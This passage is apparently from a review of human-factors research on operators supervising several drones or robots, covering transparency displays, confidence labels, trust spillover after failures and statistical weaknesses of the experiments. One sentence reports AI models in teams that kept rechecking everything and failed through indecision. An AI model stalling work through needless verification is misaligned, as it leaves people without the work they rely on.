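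The layout may explain part of this pattern. When the Recommender overlooked a condition, the only sign on the chart was an absent symbol, which is easy to miss. Operators may accept reasons that look complete without checking what they leave out.

The pooled results come from one laboratory and one task, mostly with students, but evidence from other tasks is broadly favourable. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), from the same group, cites reviews and meta-analyses that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), a systematic review, also describes experiments in which people became better at rejecting bad advice.

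### Errors that look convincing

Leaning towards agreement is sometimes reasonable, because an operator who is unsure should usually accept advice that is right 80% of the time. Whether it does harm overall depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose accepting a bad plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, and a display raises acceptance of good advice from 88% to 92%. Over a hundred missions, the operator would reject 3.2 fewer good plans. If the display also lowered the rejection rate for bad advice by two percentage points, the operator would accept 0.4 more bad plans, which would do as much harm as rejecting four good ones. The display would then do more harm than good, even though it increased the number of correct decisions.

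According to the 2024 paper, people in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues rejected bad advice less often when they had more information, and became worse overall at telling good advice from bad.

People may check the automation's reasons more carefully when they expect errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared fuller and more limited explanations in an experiment with 193 people, about half of whom used less reliable software. Fuller explanations helped people with the less reliable software accept more good advice and reject more bad advice, but they did not help people with the more reliable software catch its errors. Explanations may therefore protect operators least when errors are rare and operators have stopped looking for them.

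Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the recommendation from the supporting information. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although people seemed to study it more closely without one. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had no recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. The results suggest that people used the information mainly to make sense of the software's answer, and less to reach their own.

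In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), when some participants' trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their decisions more accurate. Making omissions visible might work better, for example by listing the conditions that the software did not use.

### The cost of reading more

People in the pooled experiments decided faster with the fuller display, even though more information usually takes longer to read. This was probably because the chart showed results they would otherwise have had to calculate themselves. They had only one decision to make at a time, with up to half a minute for each and no other vehicles to watch. An operator on a busy mission may not have time to read the chart at all.

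Tatasciore and colleagues let students decide whether to see the fuller information. The students chose it on 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, and more often when a mission looked difficult. Across the two experiments, 33 of the 161 students never asked for it. Letting students choose did not make their decisions more accurate than always giving them either display.

Some of the Army students also seem to have ignored the extra information. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 students with the fullest version named the icons for the robot's current condition, and none named the icons for its predicted condition.

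Predictions can also take attention away from more urgent work. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators with an aid that highlighted future scheduling conflicts became fixated on the schedule. *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* (Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee) reports that when missions required a lot of replanning, these operators scored lower than those who had only a timeline (p = 0.027). The highlights showed conflicts clearly but didn't show how changing the schedule would affect later targets.

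The researchers replaced the highlights with a small diagram for each drone, on which triangles grew as problems accumulated. Operators could select a target and preview what would happen if they delayed it. Fifteen people tested the redesign. One group could preview a delay's effects on the drone concerned, another could preview its effects on all four drones, and a third had only the timeline.

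The preview for a single drone produced the best scores. The preview for all four showed the consequences more completely but scored no better than the timeline alone. People who used it switched previews on and off about 18 times on average, compared with nine for the single-drone version, apparently because they found the effects hard to compare. Only about five people used each display, so a few skilled operators could have influenced the scores. Still, the result suggests that a level 3 display should first show the consequences that matter for the decision at hand. In the refuelling example, it would first show the delay to the search, and show the effects on other vehicles on request.

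### More accuracy without more trust

An explanation can improve decisions without changing how much people say they trust the automation. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 88 students accepted more good advice and decided faster with the fuller display, but the increase in their trust fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). The trust result is a weak argument against transparency if the aim is better decisions, because an operator can learn to spot one kind of error and still have the same opinion of the software as a whole.

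A rise in trust is also hard to interpret. The Recommender was equally reliable with both displays, so higher trust improved calibration only if people had trusted it too little with the basic display. They did reject some good advice with that display, which is consistent with too little trust, but mistakes in their own calculations may also have led them to reject it. A single trust rating after a block of missions cannot show whether trust was higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

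### Showing how confident the automation is

A confidence display shows the automation's estimate of how likely its advice is to be right. It is quicker to read than an explanation and could help a busy operator decide which advice to check.

McGuirl and Sarter tested such a display in 2006 with pilots who had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. It graphed an automated aid's confidence in its current advice. According to the 2024 paper, pilots who saw the graph were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. However, a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

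That strategy was reasonable given the aid's accuracy. Its advice was right 89% of the time when confidence was high and 25% when confidence was low. A pilot who rejected every low-confidence recommendation would avoid three bad ones for each good one rejected.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested confidence labels on the vehicle-selection task with 131 students. About half of them saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The labels did not improve accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Students who saw them agreed less often with advice marked "somewhat confident", which led them to reject more bad advice but also more good advice, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Fuller explanations did not help them use the labels better.

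Unlike the pilots' aid, the Recommender was right more than half the time even when its confidence was low. A student who could not check the advice should therefore have accepted it whether its confidence was labeled high or low. The labels could improve decisions only by showing students where to check more carefully, but these students had time to check every mission.

Operators with several robots might benefit more. According to the 2024 paper, alarms with several levels of certainty have helped people who were doing another task at the same time. But the experimenters made sure the labels were accurate, and real robots may misjudge their own performance.

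### Letting operators change the scheduler's goals

Operators may also find plans less puzzling if they can choose the scheduler's objectives. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, reports a test of this in the 30-person MIT experiment that Clare later reanalysed.

One group of operators had a scheduler with fixed goals. A second group could choose one goal at a time from five: covering ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The third group could select any combination of the five. Each operator flew one mission with constant orders and one in which the orders changed every five minutes.

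The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, but operators with tick boxes relabelled unknown targets more accurately than those with fixed goals (p = 0.003) and rated their own performance and confidence more highly. They also tended to answer chat questions about the mission more accurately (p = 0.057). Clare and colleagues interpret the accuracy results as a sign of better situation awareness. As in Clare's 2013 experiment, these tests treated each mission, rather than each person, as a data point, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

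Operators who chose one goal at a time found more targets in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when searching was the top priority. But they changed the scheduler's goals about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for operators with tick boxes. Three of them also destroyed a hostile target when their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues suggest that the extra interaction made errors more likely.

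Adjustable goals give operators more control but only partly explain the scheduler's decisions. An operator who has ticked "area coverage" knows the scheduler's goal, which is level 1 information, but still does not know why it sent a particular boat north. One operator with tick boxes complained that "a lot is hidden from me in the decision making" and described having to trick the scheduler into doing things. The settings could also cause new surprises. When area coverage was the only priority, the vehicles ignored search tasks the operator had created.

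Clare and colleagues suggest that adjustable goals can help build trust, but they did not measure trust directly. Operators' satisfaction with the scheduler's plans did not differ significantly among the groups.

### Interfaces for swarms

An operator cannot read a separate explanation for each robot in a large swarm, so the interface has to summarise. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, tested a tablet display with 31 people who guided 20 simulated robots to a target. Colours showed which robots were active, trapped or lost, and messages warned of hazards. People tapped the map to mark areas for the robots to avoid, or swiped to push nearby robots in one direction.

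At least one robot finished within 12 metres of the target in 98% of the 186 tasks, and at least half of the robots survived in 94%. Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that the interface was effective. But they did not test another interface or let the swarm work alone, and the robots were already programmed to search for the target, so it is unclear how much the interface contributed.

The paper also concludes that the display helped people avoid losses most when hazards appeared in scattered places, based on a median loss of 3.5 robots in those tasks and seven when hazards moved. But moving hazards may be harder to avoid with any interface. The paper reports only performance, so it does not show how the display affected trust or workload.

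In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019) compared two displays for supervising six drones. The new display turned a drone's time bar red when five seconds or less remained for its task, and showed which drone to deal with first. Thirty people completed 97.3% of tasks with the new display and 95.4% with the ordinary one. The share they completed successfully was 90.4% with the new display and 88.4% with the ordinary one. Their pupils and eye movements also suggested a lower workload with the new display.

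These gains are small, but they came from a display that showed what was urgent without explaining the automation's reasons. Experiments on transparency usually compare a fuller explanation with a sparser one. For someone supervising several robots, it would be more useful to compare an explanation with a simple signal showing which robot needs attention.

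## Trust when one robot in the team fails

When one robot in a team makes a mistake, an operator with component-specific trust still judges each robot by its own record. An operator with system-wide trust judges the team as a whole, so one robot's failures lower trust in the reliable robots too. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion. An operator who judges the team as a whole can also trust the faulty robot too much because its teammates are reliable.

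Most people fall somewhere between the two, losing more trust in the machine that failed than in the others. But Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) explain in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* that any spillover counts as system-wide trust. The term therefore covers both people who trust the other machines slightly less and people who don't distinguish between the machines at all.

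### What each kind of trust costs

Suppose four drones each label 25 vehicles as enemy or friendly. Drones A, B and C are always right. Drone D is right 60% of the time, so it makes ten mistakes. The operator can check a label against a photograph in ten seconds, and the check will always reveal whether the label is wrong.

| Labels the operator checks | Time spent | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|
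| All of D's and no others | 250 seconds | 0 |
| All 100 | 1,000 seconds | 0 |
| 25, spread evenly over the four drones | 250 seconds | 7.5 on average |
| None | 0 seconds | 10 |

An operator with component-specific trust follows the first policy. An operator with fully system-wide trust sees a team that is right 90% of the time and treats all four drones alike, and so follows one of the other three policies. Trusting A, B and C too little wastes time, and trusting D too much lets mistakes through.

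The same trade-off arises when software supervises other software. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI models working in teams, reports that after a failure some models rechecked only the teammate responsible, while others became more cautious towards the whole team. Models that kept verifying everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust.

Component-specific trust also has drawbacks. The operator must first find out that D is the faulty drone, then remember a separate record for each machine, which becomes impractical in a large team. The operator will also trust A, B and C too much if they have the same fault as D but have not shown it yet.

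### When to generalize from one failure

Suppose an operator supervises four drones, A to D, and D mislabels vehicles. If the cause is a cracked lens, the operator has no reason to doubt the other drones. But if the cause is software that confuses vehicles in shadow, and all four drones run that software, A, B and C may have been right only because they have not yet flown over shaded ground.

Operators often don't know the cause of a failure. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the other drones share D's fault, which would make them mislabel 40% of vehicles. The operator should then expect each of them to mislabel 12% of vehicles (0.3 × 0.4), so some loss of trust is reasonable. A drone with the fault would get ten labels in a row right only 0.6% of the time. If the operator checks ten of A's labels under similar conditions and all are right, the chance that A has the fault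 drops to about 0.3%, and continuing to distrust A would be a mistake.

When one machine's failure lowers people's trust in the others (the pull-down effect), the loss of trust is clearly an error only if people have had a chance to see the other machines succeed or know that those machines don't share the fault.

An operator can't reliably tell from robots' appearance whether they share a fault. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside fighter pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, two competing software suites have each flown aircraft from both manufacturers, General Atomics and Anduril. A software fault could therefore affect two aircraft that look different, or only one of two that look identical. A display showing which aircraft run the same software would help a pilot more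 than painting the aircraft different colours.

Sometimes one failure is a reason to stop using the whole system, even if everything else works. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when all its subsystems are running. If one subsystem fails, the operator can still trust the others individually but should not rely on the plant.

### Experiments with gauges and drones

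Early experiments found that people's trust can be specific to one component of a system. Lopez and colleagues describe two of these experiments, published by Lee and Moray in 1992 and 1994, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could automate or control by hand. One subsystem occasionally failed, and people's trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

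Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found system-wide trust instead. Thirty-six people monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight while doing a tracking task. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability. But the less reliable aid made up half the system, and the tracking task may have made it hard to remember which aid had made which mistakes.

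Later experiments addressed both problems. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes one with four gauges and no second task, which gave similar results. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports one with eight gauges. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right, but the faulty aid still affected how people used the others. False alarms had a larger effect than missed failures. They made people less ready to act on the other aids' alerts and less willing to assume that all was well when those aids were silent. A false alarm may do more harm because people have to respond to it, while they may not notice a missed failure.

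Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, tested a team much like the one in the example above. People supervised four simulated drones that labelled targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate and people received information about performance, they checked more labels, spent longer checking and made more mistakes. A faulty drone would cause some of these changes even if people judged each drone separately. But people also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although those drones were always right, and this is the clearest evidence of pull-down.

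According to Lopez and colleagues, the feedback in that experiment stopped people from trusting all four drones equally. Information and feedback had a similar effect in Shaw's four-drone experiment, described earlier.

The most recent drone experiment is Jackson's (2026) master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*. Participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Drone reliability was either 60% or 90%, and the errors were either false alarms or misses. A low-reliability drone made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. This extends the pull-down effect to people doing several tasks at once. However, a drone that is wrong 40% of the time is an extreme case, so the result does not show that an occasional error would do similar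 harm.

Rice and colleagues asked 94 people in an online survey to imagine a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens. In a second survey, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and some read that its low-fuel light had come on when the tank was nearly full. Rice and colleagues conclude that distrust spread to the working devices in both cases.

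These surveys are weaker evidence of a mistake in judgement than the drone experiments. The respondents had no record of the other devices' performance and might reasonably have suspected poor maintenance throughout the aircraft or car. The main statistical tests also included the failed device, which makes the size of the spillover hard to judge.

Of the personal characteristics Rice and colleagues examined, only how negatively people felt when automated devices failed predicted the loss of trust. It explained 21% of the variation for the working devices on the aircraft and 18% for those in the car. But the researchers calculated each person's loss by comparing their rating with the average rating of people who had read about no failure, so those who felt most negative about failures may have trusted automation less from the start.

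The loss of trust may spread beyond a single team or vehicle. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

### Fighter pilots with four drone wingmen

A US Air Force study of experienced pilots found no clear pull-down effect. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that 13 current and retired fighter pilots each flew six missions in a cockpit simulator with four drone wingmen. In four of the missions, one drone made an error, and the other two missions had no errors.

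*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides by project members Mator and Piper, describes the design. The faulty drone fell behind in formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilots chose one drone to strike a ground target. They also rated their trust and workload on seven-point scales.

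One drone's error did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in the other three. Pilots reported a higher workload for the faulty drone than for the reliable ones, and greater trust was associated with lower workload. Using two "SNAKE" drones and two "LION" drones instead of four of the same type had no significant effect on trust. Joseph Lyons, the lead researcher, told Dolan that the missions may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the difference between types.

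Dolan takes the results to mean that experienced pilots can distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones, but the study provides only limited support for this. No novices flew the same missions, so it can't show that experience made the difference. It also had only 13 pilots, so a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings after missions with and without an error would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust only if the drop was large, at about 0.85 standard deviations.

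Because the error was mild, any loss of trust in the other drones is even more likely to have been small. For example, if trust in the lagging drone fell by one point on the seven-point scale and trust in the others fell by a fifth as much, the second drop would be only 0.2 points, which a study this small could easily miss.

The choice of drone for the strike also doesn't show whether distrust spread from the faulty drone to the others, because pilots had to choose one of the four. Pilots who had lost a little trust in all of them might make the same choice as pilots who had lost trust only in the faulty one. Lyons was more cautious than Dolan, saying that the team had found "no evidence" of contamination and that other researchers needed to replicate the result.

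### Swarms that lose members

An operator with hundreds of robots cannot keep a record for each, but can see that some have stopped working. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) used an online study to test how such losses affect trust. The more robots a swarm lost, the less willing people were to rely on it, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets it had found. People also thought that swarms with greater losses held together less well and were worse at avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring. The researchers interpret the results as support for the theory of system-wide trust.

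But lower trust in a depleted swarm can be good judgement. A swarm that has lost half its robots has less capacity for the next search, even if it found as many targets as usual in this one. Whatever disabled those robots might also disable others. To show a pull-down effect, the researchers would need to know whether people trusted the surviving robots less than their performance justified, but the study measured only trust in the swarm as a whole.

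*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which 23 people supervised a swarm of 256 simulated robots searching for targets. One minute into each three-minute mission, the swarm lost between 5% and 50% of its robots. Participants could then change the swarm's direction once, and they earned ten cents for each target it found.

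| Average result | 5% of robots lost | 50% of robots lost |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the swarm (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.09 |
| Intention to rely on the swarm (1–5) | 3.60 | 3.22 |
| Time before changing direction | 33 seconds | 14 seconds |

None of the three measures varied significantly with the size of the loss. But the pandemic had cut recruitment short, and the differences in the table are in the direction the researchers expected, so the experiment does little to contradict the later study. It does raise doubts about whether trust ratings predict intervention, since neither rating was meaningfully related to how soon people changed the swarm's direction.

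Capiola and colleagues recommend displays that show both a swarm's performance and its health, so that operators don't abandon a swarm that still works or trust one that is doing badly. Showing the two separately would let an operator see, for example, that a swarm had lost a third of its robots but was still searching on schedule.

### Why the results differ

Expertise may be one reason the pilots' results differ from those of most students. Lopez and colleagues note that only three studies of trust in several machines lasted more than one day, and that these were among the few to find component-specific trust. People may need time to learn how each machine behaves. The pilots had only six missions with their drones, so any advantage probably came from their wider flying experience. Some military background alone is not enough, since Lopez and colleagues also cite a study of military cadets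 that found pull-down.

Workload is a less convincing explanation. Lopez and colleagues suggest that time pressure and additional tasks leave people little freedom in how they use automation, which may push them towards system-wide trust. The experiments by Keller and Rice and by Jackson fit this explanation. But participants in the four-gauge experiment showed pull-down with only one task, while the pilots showed no clear sign of it even though they had to monitor four drones, report errors and choose one for a strike.

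The realism of the pilots' simulator may have mattered because it made the error easy to trace to one aircraft. The pilots could see that aircraft fall behind, and the air battle manager told them if they missed it. Someone monitoring gauges has to work out each aid's reliability from many successes and failures. Walliser and colleagues still found pull-down when people received performance information, so knowing which machine failed may reduce the effect without removing it.

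Making robots look different has not helped much. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kluck's group in which four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. People still showed system-wide trust, perhaps because they saw each one as just another drone.

Lopez and colleagues instead had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole home and half had a different one for each room. All the lights worked perfectly at first, then the living-room system dropped to 60% reliability.

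| Average trust (0–100) | Before the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Living room, one voice | 47 | 21 |
| Other three rooms, one voice | 46 | 65 |
| Living room, four voices | 45 | 24 |
| Other three rooms, four voices | 45 | 42 |

Trust in the three reliable rooms rose with one voice but did not change significantly with four. Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as system-wide trust because failures in one room affected trust in the others, but pull-down would have lowered that trust. The living room's failures may have made the other rooms look good by comparison. Students may also have realised that they had trusted those rooms too little, since their initial ratings were below 50 for lights that always worked. The experiment does not show that separate voices prevent pull-down, because no pull-down occurred with a single voice. The number of voices also had no significant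 effect on how often students used the automation.

People may also differ in how they respond to the same failure. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes an exploratory study of three patterns: assimilation, in which trust in one machine moves towards trust in another; contrast, in which it moves away; and no bias. Group averages can hide these differences. If some of the 13 pilots trusted the other drones less after an error and others trusted them more, the average could stay the same even though few pilots judged each drone only on its own record.

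## How the experiments are built and what they cannot show

Most experiments on supervising robots have a similar design. Volunteers, often students, train briefly on a simulator, supervise its vehicles for a few minutes to an hour, and fill in questionnaires. The researchers vary one or two things, such as the automation's reliability or what volunteers are told about it, and compare average results.

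An experiment can give each condition to different people or all conditions to the same people. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill and temperament, so comparisons between groups usually need more participants, as *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) points out for studies of people who meet a robot by chance. But some treatments can't be undone. For example, a person who has read that a scheduler makes poor decisions can't then fly a mission as if they hadn't. Clare therefore never gave an operator more than one set of comments or one reference line, and varied only the delay in the display from one mission to the next.

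Repeated missions also give people practice. In their second mission, Clare's operators spent 16% less time on each new plan and responded to messages 21% faster. He balanced the order of the two conditions so that practice would not favour either.

### Ratings that repeat what people have read

An operator who reads praise for a scheduler and then rates it highly may trust it more, or may be giving the answer the researchers seem to want. Clare's two passages made that answer easy to guess. Besides quotations, each included a statistic from the same earlier experiment. The favourable passage reported that 87% of participants had found the scheduler fast enough, and the unfavourable one that 53% had disagreed with its plans and wanted to assign tasks by hand.

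A wish to please is unlikely to explain all of the results. If operators had just repeated what they read, the unfavourable passage should have lowered trust ratings about as clearly as the favourable one raised them, but it did not. Among gamers, the comments also seemed to affect how often people intervened, which takes more effort than giving a higher rating.

However, the passages described behaviour as well as opinions. One favourable passage reads, "I usually just accepted the plan created by the automated scheduler." The writer of an unfavourable one felt they had to "trick it into doing things". New operators may have copied these habits without changing their trust in the scheduler. Comments that evaluate the scheduler without mentioning how anyone used it would be a better test of trust.

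### Questions that interrupt the mission

Clare asked for ratings every two minutes rather than every minute because operators typically requested a new plan once or twice a minute, and pilot tests suggested that the longer interval was not too intrusive. But he counted the time spent answering as busy time, so measuring trust slightly raised the measured workload. The questions also reminded operators throughout the mission that the researchers were interested in their trust.

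In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, researchers paused each 15-minute trial four times to ask participants about the situation. They also had participants think aloud, with prompts such as "What are you going to do next?" Someone who has to answer that question may make a plan they would not otherwise have made.

Everyone in an experiment gets the same interruptions, so the interruptions alone cannot create a difference between conditions. They can hide one, for example if repeated questions about trust make every operator more critical. Neither experiment had a group without interruptions for comparison. The closest check is the earlier MIT experiment, in which 30 operators gave no trust ratings during missions. Their teams covered 61.7% of the area, compared with 63.0% in the 2013 experiment, so the questions probably did little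 harm to the search.

### Sixty-five tests

Clare's summary of the experiment lists 65 statistical tests on 24 measures. If none of his treatments had any effect, about three tests would still give a p-value below 0.05 on average. Twelve did, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could explain several. Six of the twelve tests were of ratings, four were of response times, and the other two concerned relabelled targets and targets destroyed by mistake.

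The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0008. Three results fall below it: operators' confidence, their trust during missions, and their mistakes in destroying targets. This correction is strict, and a researcher who names one main outcome in advance does not need it for that outcome. Clare did this by making a prediction about area coverage, but none of the three treatments had a significant overall effect on it.

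### Groups chosen after the results

The reported 10% gain in coverage applied only to gamers, whom Clare examined separately after seeing the data. He had also recorded operators' age, gender, sleep, television viewing and comfort with computers, and could have divided them by any of these. If a treatment has no effect and an experimenter tests it in ten unrelated subgroups, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will give a p-value below 0.05.

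A claim that a treatment works only for gamers also needs a direct test of whether its effect differs between gamers and non-gamers. Unfavourable comments were associated with better coverage among gamers and slightly worse coverage among non-gamers, but a rough calculation from the averages gives a p-value between 0.07 and 0.2 for the difference between these effects.

Clare did run such a test on mouse clicks, a measure he added after the experiment. Gamers averaged 381 clicks per mission with unfavourable comments and 277 with favourable ones, while non-gamers averaged 348 and 343 (p = 0.019). This is some of the best evidence that gamers and non-gamers reacted differently to the comments, though more clicking does not necessarily mean better searching. He recommended repeating the analysis with more gamers and non-gamers.

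### One person, two missions

Two missions by the same person provide less evidence than two missions by different people. If r is the correlation between a person's two results, 96 missions provide as much evidence as 96 / (1 + r) independent ones. That is 96 if the results are unrelated, 64 if r is 0.5, and 48 if each person performs equally well both times.

The clearest example is Clare's analysis of the final trust questionnaire, which each operator completed only once. He reports that military experience was associated with lower trust scores (a correlation of −0.308, p = 0.002). That p-value is right for 96 scores, but there were only 48 operators, so he appears to have counted each score twice. With 48 scores, the p-value would be about 0.03, above the 0.008 threshold he had set for this analysis.

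Readers can often spot double counting from the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of independent observations. The test of how often gamers replanned has 20 degrees of freedom, although 11 people in two groups allow only nine. The main tests of coverage have 41, which is correct for 48 people in Clare's design, so double counting does not weaken the finding that the comments had no significant effect on coverage overall.

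### How many gamers a better test would need

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The first step in calculating how many gamers this would take is to divide the difference in coverage by the typical spread of the scores. Average coverage was 66.0% with unfavourable comments and 59.6% with favourable ones, and the standard deviations were 8.4 and 9.2:

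Typical standard deviation = √((8.4² + 9.2²) / 2) = 8.8

Effect size = (66.0 − 59.6) / 8.8 = 0.73

The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.73² = 29.4, or about 30

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power. The standard deviations describe single missions, and averaging two missions per person would remove some of the noise. A repeat with two missions each would need between 15 and 30 gamers per group, depending on how similar each person's missions were. On the same assumptions, Clare's original comparison, with five gamers in one group and six in the other, had a 19% to 33% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

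Thirty may still be too few, because the effects found in small studies tend to be overestimates. With only 11 gamers, each counted once, the difference in coverage would have had to be at least about 8.5 to 12 points to be statistically significant. A real effect of six points could therefore reach significance only if chance inflated it. If the true effect is half the observed one, a study with one mission per person would need about 120 gamers per group.

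The full experiment had 16 people per group, which made it a much better test of the comments. The CHAS model had predicted that unfavourable comments would give 8.3 points more coverage than favourable ones, and the experiment had at least about a 70% chance of detecting a difference that large. The actual difference was 0.5 points (62.9% and 62.4%). Allowing for sampling error, a true average gain of more than about seven points is unlikely.

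A sample-size calculation made before a study is only as reliable as the effect size it assumes. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) took its assumed effect size from related work, calculated that it needed 27 participants, and recruited 32. The calculation used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction and so needs fewer participants.

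*A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) calculated statistical power after collecting data. A sample of 25 had only a 41% chance of clearly supporting the prediction for one question, while a follow-up experiment had 90% power for another. The same number of people can therefore be enough for one question and too few for another. But power calculated from an observed effect is too high if chance exaggerated that effect.

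### When the treatment does not work

An experiment on the effects of trust first has to change people's trust. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tried to find a reliable way to do this for later US Army research on fatigue. Twenty-two Army drone operators each flew a 60-minute mission in the Army's simulator. They searched for a person in a busy civilian area and also tested an aid that reported armoured vehicles. The aid was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% for the others.

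Based on earlier experiments, the researchers expected an effect size of 1.0, but they found less than 0.2. Neither of two trust questionnaires showed a significant difference (p = 0.77 and p = 0.82). The pandemic had cut the planned sample from 34 to 22, so the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting even the expected effect. The result therefore does not rule out a moderate effect. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 390 people per group.

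Wilson and colleagues then reported differences on two individual statements. Operators with the more accurate aid, for example, agreed more strongly that they believed the system rather than themselves when they were uncertain. The researchers also grouped operators by tiredness and found that accuracy affected trust most among the most tired. They conclude that accuracy is a key factor in trust, although they state in the abstract that the manipulation did not work.

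The evidence for the fatigue result is weak. Three levels of fatigue and two levels of accuracy make six groups, with fewer than four people in each on average. Operators rated their fatigue after the mission, so a less accurate aid may have partly caused it. They took part in the evening, mostly after a duty day of more than 12 hours, so few can have been well rested.

When a treatment does not change what it was meant to change, the experiment provides little evidence about the theory behind it. Clare's high reference line did not raise expectations, so his results do not show whether higher expectations would make operators intervene more. But they are useful to a designer considering such a line. The Army result is also useful to trainers, because it suggests that operators may work with an aid for an hour without forming a clear view of its accuracy.

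### Failed replications of social priming

The word "priming" has a poor reputation in psychology because of research on social priming, in which subtle cues supposedly change behaviour. In one well-known example, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* reviewed 70 close replications of 49 such findings. The effect was smaller than the original in 94% of them. Only 12 (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction, and all 12 were among the 18 replications that involved an original author.

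These failures are little reason to doubt most of the experiments on operators, because those experiments give people relevant information. Someone who reads that earlier users disagreed with a scheduler's plans, for example, has an ordinary reason to check those plans. The failures are a stronger reason to doubt experiments that use pleasant or unpleasant pictures. They also cast some doubt on Clare's suggestion that the unfavourable comments triggered habits gamers had learned from video games.

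A study with relevant information can still fail to replicate for other reasons, such as a small sample or flexible analysis. The size of the problem in research on robots is "yet unknown", according to IEEE RO-MAN's *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), a workshop page. A follow-up workshop, *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, is preparing for replications across several laboratories, but researchers still have to decide which findings and robots are suitable. The gamer result would be a cheap candidate because replicating it requires a simulator but no robots.

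### Students and professionals

Clare tested students and researchers because nobody yet had the job he was studying. That reason is weaker now that police and delivery pilots supervise several drones at once.

Clare's five participants with military experience scored much lower on the final trust questionnaire than the other 43. He suggests that military operators may lose trust faster when automation performs badly, because their mistakes can endanger their team. But a questionnaire given only at the end cannot show how fast trust fell, and these five may have started with less trust. The comments they read probably don't explain their low scores, since three read favourable comments and two read unfavourable ones. Clare also cites a study of navigation aids for ships in which civilians seemed more receptive than military personnel in interviews, but the two groups' trust did not differ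 significantly after they tried a prototype.

*Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 drone operators. Those who had flown crewed aircraft for at least 100 hours rated drones as less trustworthy than the others did, but were no less inclined to trust automation in general. Flying experience may therefore affect how people judge drones in particular. The survey cannot show that experience caused the difference, because experienced pilots may also be older or use different drones.

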